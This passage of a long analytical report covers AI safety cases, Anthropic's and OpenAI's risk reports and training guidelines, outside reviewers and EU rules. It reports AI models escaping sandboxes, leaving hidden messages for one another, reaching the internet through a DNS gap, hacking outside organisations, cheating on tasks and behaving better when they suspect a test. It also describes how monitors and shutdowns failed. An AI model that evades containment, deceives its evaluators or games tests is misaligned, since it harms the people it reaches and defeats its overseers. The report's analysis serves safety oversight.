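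The word "later" extends the claim to disasters that happen after the deployment window but result from something a model did during it. A disaster in 2027 would count against the claim if it came from a security flaw that a model had secretly planted in 2025. The drawback is that nobody can ever declare the claim correct.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), a talk by the pilot's lead author, describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report. The team examined nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Bowman also warns that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, and that the usual division of arguments into capability, alignment and control is inadequate for them.

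Bowman's title calls the pilot a safety case, but when Anthropic published the report, the company contrasted it with a safety case and described it as laying out the existing level of risk. A safety case has to argue that the risk is below some limit, while a risk report can describe the risk and leave the reader to decide whether it is acceptable. Greenblatt prefers risk reports for this reason.

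The pilot also came too late to inform the release of Opus 4, which had been on sale since May 2025. The pilot covered evidence up to 20 August, and METR's review appeared on 28 October. METR and an internal team at Anthropic both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the argument and evidence. Anthropic let both groups read the passages it withheld from the public and asked whether withholding them was appropriate.

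### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. (A system card is a company's description of a new model and its tests.) Risk reports now cover all the company's models together. If Anthropic builds a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it has to discuss how that model affects the last report.

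A scheduled date or a significantly more capable model can therefore trigger an update, which is better than relying on either alone. But Anthropic decides which models count as significantly more capable. Outsiders also see the evidence only after a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August 2026 report described the situation on 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier.

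The rating changed slowly. For Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, rated it very low but higher than for previous models. The first summary in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected on 25 June to "very low" to match the body of the document.

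In August, Anthropic deliberately raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in hacking tests, which is a legitimate reason to raise a very low estimate. This was a major finding, but the same one-word difference had appeared in June because of an editing mistake, and the labels don't show how much the risk had changed.

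The rating stayed at "low" in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The November assessment, part of the model's system card, is a "delta" that describes changes from the previous assessment, so the full argument is in the August assessment.

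### The eight claims of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and treats the company's other models more briefly. It rests on eight claims, which in simplified form are:

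1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as an ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Misalignment that is unknown, severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
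6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The company has considered enough threats.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment is low.

In the 2024 proposal's terms, the first claim is an inability argument, the next three mostly concern trustworthiness, and the fifth and sixth concern control. Anthropic doesn't rely on any one of them alone. The seventh claim concerns completeness, which Anthropic argues for and the chlorine tank's engineers only assumed.

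The fifth claim has separate parts for internal and external use, and Anthropic considers a catastrophe less likely from external use than from internal use. That seems plausible, because staff can give a model access to the company's code and research. A safety case written only for public release would not cover this larger share of the risk. It would also leave out Model 2, which Anthropic had no plan to release, according to an August report by Axios.

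Combining the claims is the hard part. Anthropic supports the third claim, "very unlikely", with four subclaims. These are that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with adversarially designed training, "somewhat unlikely" given the training these models received, and "unlikely" given an assessment of their alignment.

Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. (These numbers are illustrative and not Anthropic's.) Suppose also that each line of evidence would bring an observer who began at 50% down to the stated figure. If the four lines are independent, the odds multiply:

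1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 ≈ 0.0023

This is a probability of about 0.2%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if the four lines all rest on the same evidence, together they are no better than the strongest one alone, and the probability is 10%.

The sixth claim, that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, reduces the risk further. If that phrase means 60%, the chance of pervasive misalignment that the safeguards would fail to stop is about 0.1% with independent evidence and 4% without it. A catastrophe would also require the model to try something harmful, so neither figure is an estimate of the final risk. Still, two people who accept every phrase in the argument could reach figures that differ by a factor of about forty.

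### What outside reviewers disputed

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings more readily than with the arguments behind them. In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several subclaims weak and in need of more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

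This is reasonable evidence after a release, but it isn't available beforehand and covers only known incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering records to share with METR, the company found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real outside system during a test in January. The incident happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was still true, but METR might have been less confident had it known.

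METR then reviewed the August report twice, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

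METR also saw extensive non-public data for the section on automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it disagrees about whether those models had reached Anthropic's early warning threshold, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed it.

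Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" misalignment rating for the November model but rejects Anthropic's decision that the model had not triggered the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each system card at length, cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Mowshowitz describes the risk ratings in general with the line "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," and thinks this leads to good decisions most of the time, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its rating for biological weapons.

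Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

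METR's disagreement over the early warning threshold suggests that it does more than approve what Anthropic writes. The objection about authority is harder to answer because, in safety-case terms, METR is only a reviewer, while Anthropic is both developer and decision-maker. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, it could have published its opinion, at least where Anthropic had given up its veto over publication, but it could not have stopped anyone from using the model.

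### "Low" as a limit

The document's wording allows one reader to take "low" to mean less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe over the next six months, and another to take it to mean less than 1 in 50. If new evidence puts the risk at 1 in 200, the first reader will think that Anthropic's claim has failed, and the second will think that it still holds.

The full claim about sabotage is even vaguer, because a model must not pose a "significant" risk of actions that contribute "significantly" to a catastrophe. "Low" can also refer to more than one quantity. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Two of the eight claims concern expected harm, which combines them. A low expected harm could come from a small chance of killing millions or a larger chance of killing a few people.

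Rating risk in words rather than numbers has some merit. The arithmetic on the third claim would look scientific in a risk report, but every input was a guess. Anthropic's description of the pilot also partly justifies the lack of a threshold, because a company that is only reporting the level of risk doesn't need one. This reasoning works for informing the public, but less well if a regulator or the company's own board uses the rating to decide whether to release a model, since someone then has to know which rating is too high.

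HSE also used words for nuclear risk, but it attached numbers to phrases such as "broadly acceptable". Anthropic could similarly define "low" as a range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over six months. A range would avoid false precision and still give reviewers a claim they could reject. Anthropic could also list in advance the events that would raise its rating from "low" to "moderate", without giving any probabilities.

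Other companies have done no better at setting limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and G42. It uses 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scores each company on every criterion, with supporting quotations and a reason for each score.

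Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody could measure, either quantitatively or qualitatively. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it or see when it weakens.

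The scores reflect only whether a framework contained a commitment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore score badly and behave well, or the reverse. The study also predates Anthropic's new policy of February 2026, so the 34% may not apply to the current version. The low scores do not simply mean that the task is impossible, since a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%.

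### Risk compared with what

A company can also report marginal risk, the risk that its model adds to a baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack at 1.5% once a new model is on the market. (The figures are invented.)

| Baseline | Yearly chance in the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI models | 1.0% | 0.5 percentage points |
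| Rivals' models only | 1.4% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Rivals' models and the company's previous model | 1.45% | 0.05 percentage points |

If the limit is 0.2 percentage points, the model fails against the first baseline and passes against the other two. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

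Considering rivals' models when assessing the risk from Anthropic's model makes some sense for misuse, because attackers can switch models. It makes much less sense for sabotage, because Anthropic's model is no safer if a rival's model might also try to escape its developer's control. The two risks add up, so the sensible baseline for sabotage is a world without Anthropic's model.

Anthropic's main sabotage claims follow this approach, but between reports it compares new models with its own earlier ones. In July 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, that Fable 5 had posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. This saves a lot of work, and the logic is sound as long as the older assessment is right. But about three weeks later, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low".

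A long chain of comparisons can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model is 20% riskier than the last, a reviewer might see no important change at any step, yet after six models the risk has roughly tripled. A full risk report every three to six months should catch this, provided Anthropic reassesses the total risk from scratch instead of adding up the estimated changes.

### Models that recognise tests

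All of these ratings depend partly on how models behave in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a British government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Discarding the runs in which a model suspects a test could remove much of the evidence. If a model gets through 1,000 test runs without doing anything harmful, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such runs is below about 0.3%. If the tester discards 960 of them because the model suspected a test, the remaining 40 only allow the same confidence that the rate is below about 7%. Those 40 may also be a poor sample, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

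Discarding every run in which the model suspects a test is probably too strict, because what matters is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway. It may also suspect a test during ordinary work, and the suspicion would then restrain it there too.

Anthropic measured something closer to this for Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The British figure of 96% measures something different, because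 it counts cases where the model merely considered the possibility that it was being tested.

A small outside experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If other tests are equally easy to recognise, they could understate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating about fivefold. But the experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

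The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in experiments that followed the British incident, and that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Test scores alone can't settle this, because either cause would produce the same improvement.

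In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model believes it is in a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice will lose much more confidence from a failed test than they gain from a passed one.

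Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This would most affect the fourth subclaim about pervasive misalignment, the alignment assessment. In the illustrative calculation, removing that subclaim raises the chance of pervasive misalignment from about 0.2% to 2%, even if the other three are independent. They may not be, because experience with earlier models also comes partly from tests those models could have recognised.

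## OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases before training

Anthropic's risk reports describe models it has already built. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write their safety argument earlier, while a model is still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It expects that making them as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

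In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Many of these tasks now involve running code or using online tools, so a model that isn't properly isolated during training can do damage long before customers use it.

### Why the window moved earlier

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during an internal OpenAI hacking test. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test apart from one another and from the internet. The agents left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that supplies software packages, and they reached the internet through the same service. Clymer and colleagues had warned in 2024 about hidden channels where AI systems could leave each other messages.

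In the second incident, on 20 September, a research model found a gap during training in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and nobody stopped the model by hand until two and a half hours later.

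Other companies have had this problem too. Anthropic's agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed that a model had reached real organisations during an evaluation. A safety case whose deployment window opened at public release would have covered none of these incidents, unless the developer counted training and testing as internal deployment.

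OpenAI's earlier policies covered this period only in part. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessments to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases. The *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, requires safeguards during development, but only once a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold. On 7 August, a month after a different model had led the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI determined that its forthcoming Astra models might have reached that threshold in hacking.

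OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and it published the guidelines during this pause.

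### Three safeguards to argue for

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed Chinese account of the guidelines. The document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Alignment training should make the model less likely to misbehave. Developers would check training data automatically and by hand, improve the graders, and use AI agents to find and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. A model that earns high scores by cheating may learn to look for shortcuts elsewhere. TechSpot reported that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Developers would also track whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.

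Containment covers both the sandbox, which is the restricted environment where the model runs, and the infrastructure underneath it. The July agents got out through the infrastructure, so a safety case about the sandbox alone would have missed the weakness. The guidelines also call for red teams to constantly try to break out, and for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.

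In August OpenAI said it had designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. This resembles the aviation rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A month later, a single gap in DNS filtering seems to have been enough to give a model that access. The incident shows why a safety case needs evidence about the system as built. It doesn't prove that the design was wrong, because OpenAI had only started to introduce its stricter requirements.

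Monitoring should catch nearly every known kind of misbehaviour, even if that means more false alarms. OpenAI's system starts with detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more computing power. The company estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A developer would still have to explain what protects it from kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

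All three requirements concern what the developer does, so a company could meet them all and still have a model that is too dangerous to train. To turn the document into a safety case, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough for this particular training run.

### The dissent report and the vetoes

Once the document is finished, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The report serves much the same purpose as the risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommended. Having to write a criticism would also make it harder for a reviewer to repeat what happened with the Nimrod, where the independent adviser signed off work it hadn't read.

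However, the dissenter is still an employee, who may have to write that one of the company's most valuable projects is too dangerous to continue. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms and worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account, and the dispute it describes was about contact with outsiders and access to information, not about a dissent report. But if staff are afraid to speak, their dissent reports will probably be milder than they should be. An author from outside the company would risk less by writing a critical report.

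The safety case and the dissent report then go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research division, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, so the new arrangement gives more people the power to refuse.

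Suppose a safety case has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. If they all rely on the same dissent report and it misses the flaw, the chance could be little better than 50%. Vetoes can also block safe runs. If each reviewer would wrongly veto 5% of them, three independent reviewers would block about 14%. That seems acceptable when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it will put pressure on reviewers to use the veto rarely.

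Two of the three reviewers also lead research and presumably want it to succeed. To offset this, the guidelines hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This gives them a personal reason to take safety seriously, though it could also tempt them to play down incidents.

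### Automatic pauses and findings that defeat the case

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This is a good default because a sleeping engineer or a broken pager then delays the run instead of leaving the model unsupervised.

But the rule, as 卜 describes it, would not have stopped the run on 20 September. A person acknowledged that alert after three minutes, and the model kept going. Under OpenAI's stricter August procedure, when the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the September alert belonged in that category, the pause came about two hours late. A safety case should therefore state how long stopping a run takes after an alert, and the developer should test that claim with drills.

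A new finding can also invalidate a safety case even if no alarm has gone off. If five training runs use the same type of sandbox and a researcher discovers a way out of it, all five safety cases lose part of their evidence, even if no model has used it. The guidelines require a plan for pausing every affected run at once. This requirement follows from the presumption that a system is unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise. The plan is much easier to carry out if someone has recorded which runs depend on which safeguards.

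A misaligned model may already have written training data for other models or graded their answers, and pausing a training run doesn't undo the effects. 凤凰网 reports that developers should therefore be able to trace every such use and remove its effects if necessary. In the September case, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment measures.

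After a serious incident, the guidelines call for experiments to find the cause. Researchers might repeat the training without one ingredient, or replay the same situation many times to see how often the behaviour recurs. Staff would get regular updates and could request the original records. The company would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings and improvements when the investigation ends. In an earlier incident, one of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September.

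The duty to publish applies to these investigations, so outsiders would learn most about the arguments that had already failed. The safety cases themselves go to internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and to auditors with enough access to check the claims.

### A safety case with no limit

The guidelines are clearest about what counts as the system and who decides. The system includes the training run, the sandbox, the infrastructure, the monitors and the staff who answer alerts. OpenAI's senior leaders make the decision.

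The guidelines are less clear about what a safety case should claim. When the September model contacted a chatbot, it did no obvious harm, but it got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. This would have disproved a claim that no model in training would reach the internet, but not a claim that training would not cause a catastrophe. The first claim is much easier to check and would give earlier warning, but the developer would still have to explain how it relates to a catastrophe.

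The window opens before a training run starts or continues, but has no fixed end. Because training changes the model, tests from the first week may be poor evidence about the model in the tenth, which could be much better at hacking. A developer could allow for this by making the safety case valid only up to a certain score on hacking tests, much as Buhl and colleagues' sketch expires after a set amount of improvement.

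The largest gap in the guidelines is that they set no maximum acceptable probability of harm. A developer might estimate the probability of harm from the three safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a model makes a serious attempt to escape in one run out of 20, containment fails against one attempt in 50, and monitoring fails to stop one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, a model gets loose on the internet in one run out of 10,000. If a model clever enough to escape the sandbox also evades the monitors half the time, this happens in one run out of 2,000.

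Without a limit, nobody can say whether a risk of one in 2,000 is acceptable. One reviewer might tolerate one in 1,000 and another only one in 5,000. Since either can veto the run, the stricter reviewer's private opinion becomes the limit, and it changes when that person leaves. A limit per run would not be enough. A company that did 50 runs a year, each with a risk of one in 2,000, would have about a 2.5% chance per year of at least one such escape. It would need a yearly limit covering all its training, for the same reason that an evaluator needs one for a series of short deployment windows.

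OpenAI may be right that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. A company could still set limits on things it can measure, such as the number of staged escapes its monitors miss.

### From design to retirement

Feakins and colleagues think that a safety case should begin when a developer designs a system and continue until the system is retired. Some of the most important decisions are made long before release, so a test on release day comes too late to influence them. For example, a developer could change the training data or methods so that the model knows less about biological weapons. Before building a new kind of model, managers could ask whether better performance is worth making the model's reasoning harder for people to read.

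Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and colleagues for concentrating on deployment decisions and treating training as a possible extension. They also object to a separate "pretraining safety case", an idea from researchers at the AI Security Institute, because the stages of development affect one another. They disagree with the implication that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for weak systems. A more capable system is harder to understand, so they think it depends more on the competence of the people around it. The failed shutdown in September gives this view some support, since the response failed even though the monitors worked.

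Clymer and colleagues have a good reply. Their definition of deployment already includes private use inside the company and testing in a less secure environment than before, and they say their framework "could also be adapted to decisions about whether to continue AI training". A developer could therefore start a new deployment window for each test or training run. Tying the argument to a decision also helps because somebody has to say yes or no on a particular day. If the developer instead keeps adding to one document throughout a model's life, it might never have to make that choice.

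The July breach exposes a weakness in this reply. OpenAI thought the test environment was sealed, so it never decided to move the model somewhere less secure. Under a narrow reading of the definition, no deployment took place and nobody had to write a safety case, even though OpenAI would have needed one to discover that the environment wasn't sealed. OpenAI's guidelines avoid this problem for training because they require a safety case to start or continue a run, however secure the environment seems.

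The guidelines start with reinforcement learning, which is later than Feakins and colleagues want. By then the developer has chosen the model's design and pre-trained the model on text. Pre-training is less urgent in one respect, because a model that only predicts text takes no actions and has little chance to break into anything. But the choice of design can determine whether monitoring will work later. A sensible arrangement would be a single safety case that starts with the design, plus a formal decision before each new stage. This would keep both the connections that Feakins and colleagues care about and the clear decisions that Clymer and colleagues want.

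### Three stages and a faster stop

On 18 November OpenAI described a system that is fairly close to this arrangement, though it too starts with training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it enters the next one. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages as follows:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
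|---|---|---|
| Research | training, testing and use in isolated environments | containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | staff use it for real work, outside the isolated environments | alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | individuals and organisations use it | alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

(A classifier here is a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests or actions.)

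OpenAI relies on containment during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary, and tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get through them. Research can also be riskier than public use in some ways, because the models haven't finished their safety training, they perform huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually, and researchers sometimes run them on an unusual scale, as when 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

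Once a model is deployed internally, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so the developer can no longer argue that the model is contained. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. In the terms of the 2024 proposal, the safety case now relies less on control and more on trustworthiness, although OpenAI still monitors everything that frontier models do at this stage.

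The company also built a central "Control Room" that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop works even if a researcher's own program has no shutdown function, and if the Control Room fails, the models stop too. This addresses the broken shutdown of 20 September. If someone had given the order when they acknowledged that alert, the model would have stopped less than 20 minutes after it contacted the chatbot, rather than nearly three hours after. But someone still has to give the order, and a capable model could do a lot in 20 minutes.

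Outsiders have also gained some access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The September guidelines also give vetoes only to OpenAI's leaders.

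### Shared checks at thresholds nobody has set

A company that pauses alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who holds one of the vetoes, had already written in *An Alien Mind*, as paraphrased by Mowshowitz (2026), that OpenAI would hold back further scaling if necessary but could not solve the problem by itself. On 30 November the company proposed rules for every frontier developer. The rules would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require developers to show, at each successive threshold, that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

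OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate and fairly hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text. It is best at tracking progress in pre-training, which the September guidelines left out. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss the kind of progress that led to the guidelines.

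The proposal leaves open both the first threshold and the evidence needed to pass it. A developer can use a perplexity score to decide when to stop and check, but not to decide whether the monitoring is good enough to continue. As a partial answer to the second question, Korbak and colleagues want companies that rely on monitoring to avoid any development that makes their models harder to monitor. Companies could follow this rule without agreeing on a probability of harm, and reviewers could test it by planting the same kinds of misbehaviour in the old and new models and comparing how often the monitors catch it. But the rule only prevents monitoring from getting worse. If the monitors already miss 20% of serious attempts, a new model could pass the check even though they still miss 20%.

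## Laws and bills in Europe, the United States and Britain

OpenAI's shared checks would bind its rivals only if the rivals agreed to them or a government made them compulsory. The European Union and California already have laws in force on the largest risks from AI models. In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons called for legislation too, and Anthropic and its chief executive have proposed rules for the United States. None of these laws or proposals sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. They differ mainly in what a developer must argue and what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe.

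### Europe: the provider writes the limit

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, as quoted in guidance for medical device makers by the consultancy Emergo by UL, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no threshold in deaths or money, and it includes harms well short of a catastrophe. In July 2025 the duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). That threshold is a tenth of the training computation in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

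Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies choose whether to sign the Code, and following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the Act. But Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that in practice the EU enforces the Act through the Code.

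Under the Code, a provider may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, using a test it writes itself. For each major risk, such as hacking or loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may use words such as "moderate".

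These tiers are capability thresholds, so the Code also requires the provider to justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to provide much the same justification. Two providers could still justify very different levels of risk equally carefully, and the Code gives no figure for judging which of them had accepted too much.

The provider must add a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model, for improvements after the assessment, and for safeguards that people get around. In an invented example, a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its past tests have underestimated models by up to 10 percentage points, and it expects better tools to add 15 points before the next assessment. It should then add the safeguards when a model scores 25%. A provider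 that expected only five points of progress could wait until 35%, so a reviewer would need to see the forecast as well as the score.

### How close a model report comes to a safety case

Before selling a model, a signatory writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The report has all four components of a safety case:

- The objective is that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.
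- The argument is a detailed justification of that claim, including the safety margins.
- The evidence includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by outside evaluators.
- The scope includes how the provider expects people to use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

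The Code formally applies to models, not to the systems built from them, but the assessment should take account of the software around the model and the computing power available to it, as far as the provider can foresee them. The report therefore covers more than the model alone, but less than Clymer and colleagues' macrosystem, which includes the human reviewers.

The biggest difference from a nuclear safety case is that nobody outside the company has to accept the report before release. The provider only has to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it supplies the justification without delay. Officials might therefore read the argument on release day and see most of the evidence three weeks later.

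The Code also doesn't require the provider to break its main claim into smaller ones or to have anyone argue the opposite. It does encourage providers to separate some roles. A provider can satisfy the rules on responsibility by, among other things, putting a senior executive who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, by contrast, two of the named leaders with a veto run research.

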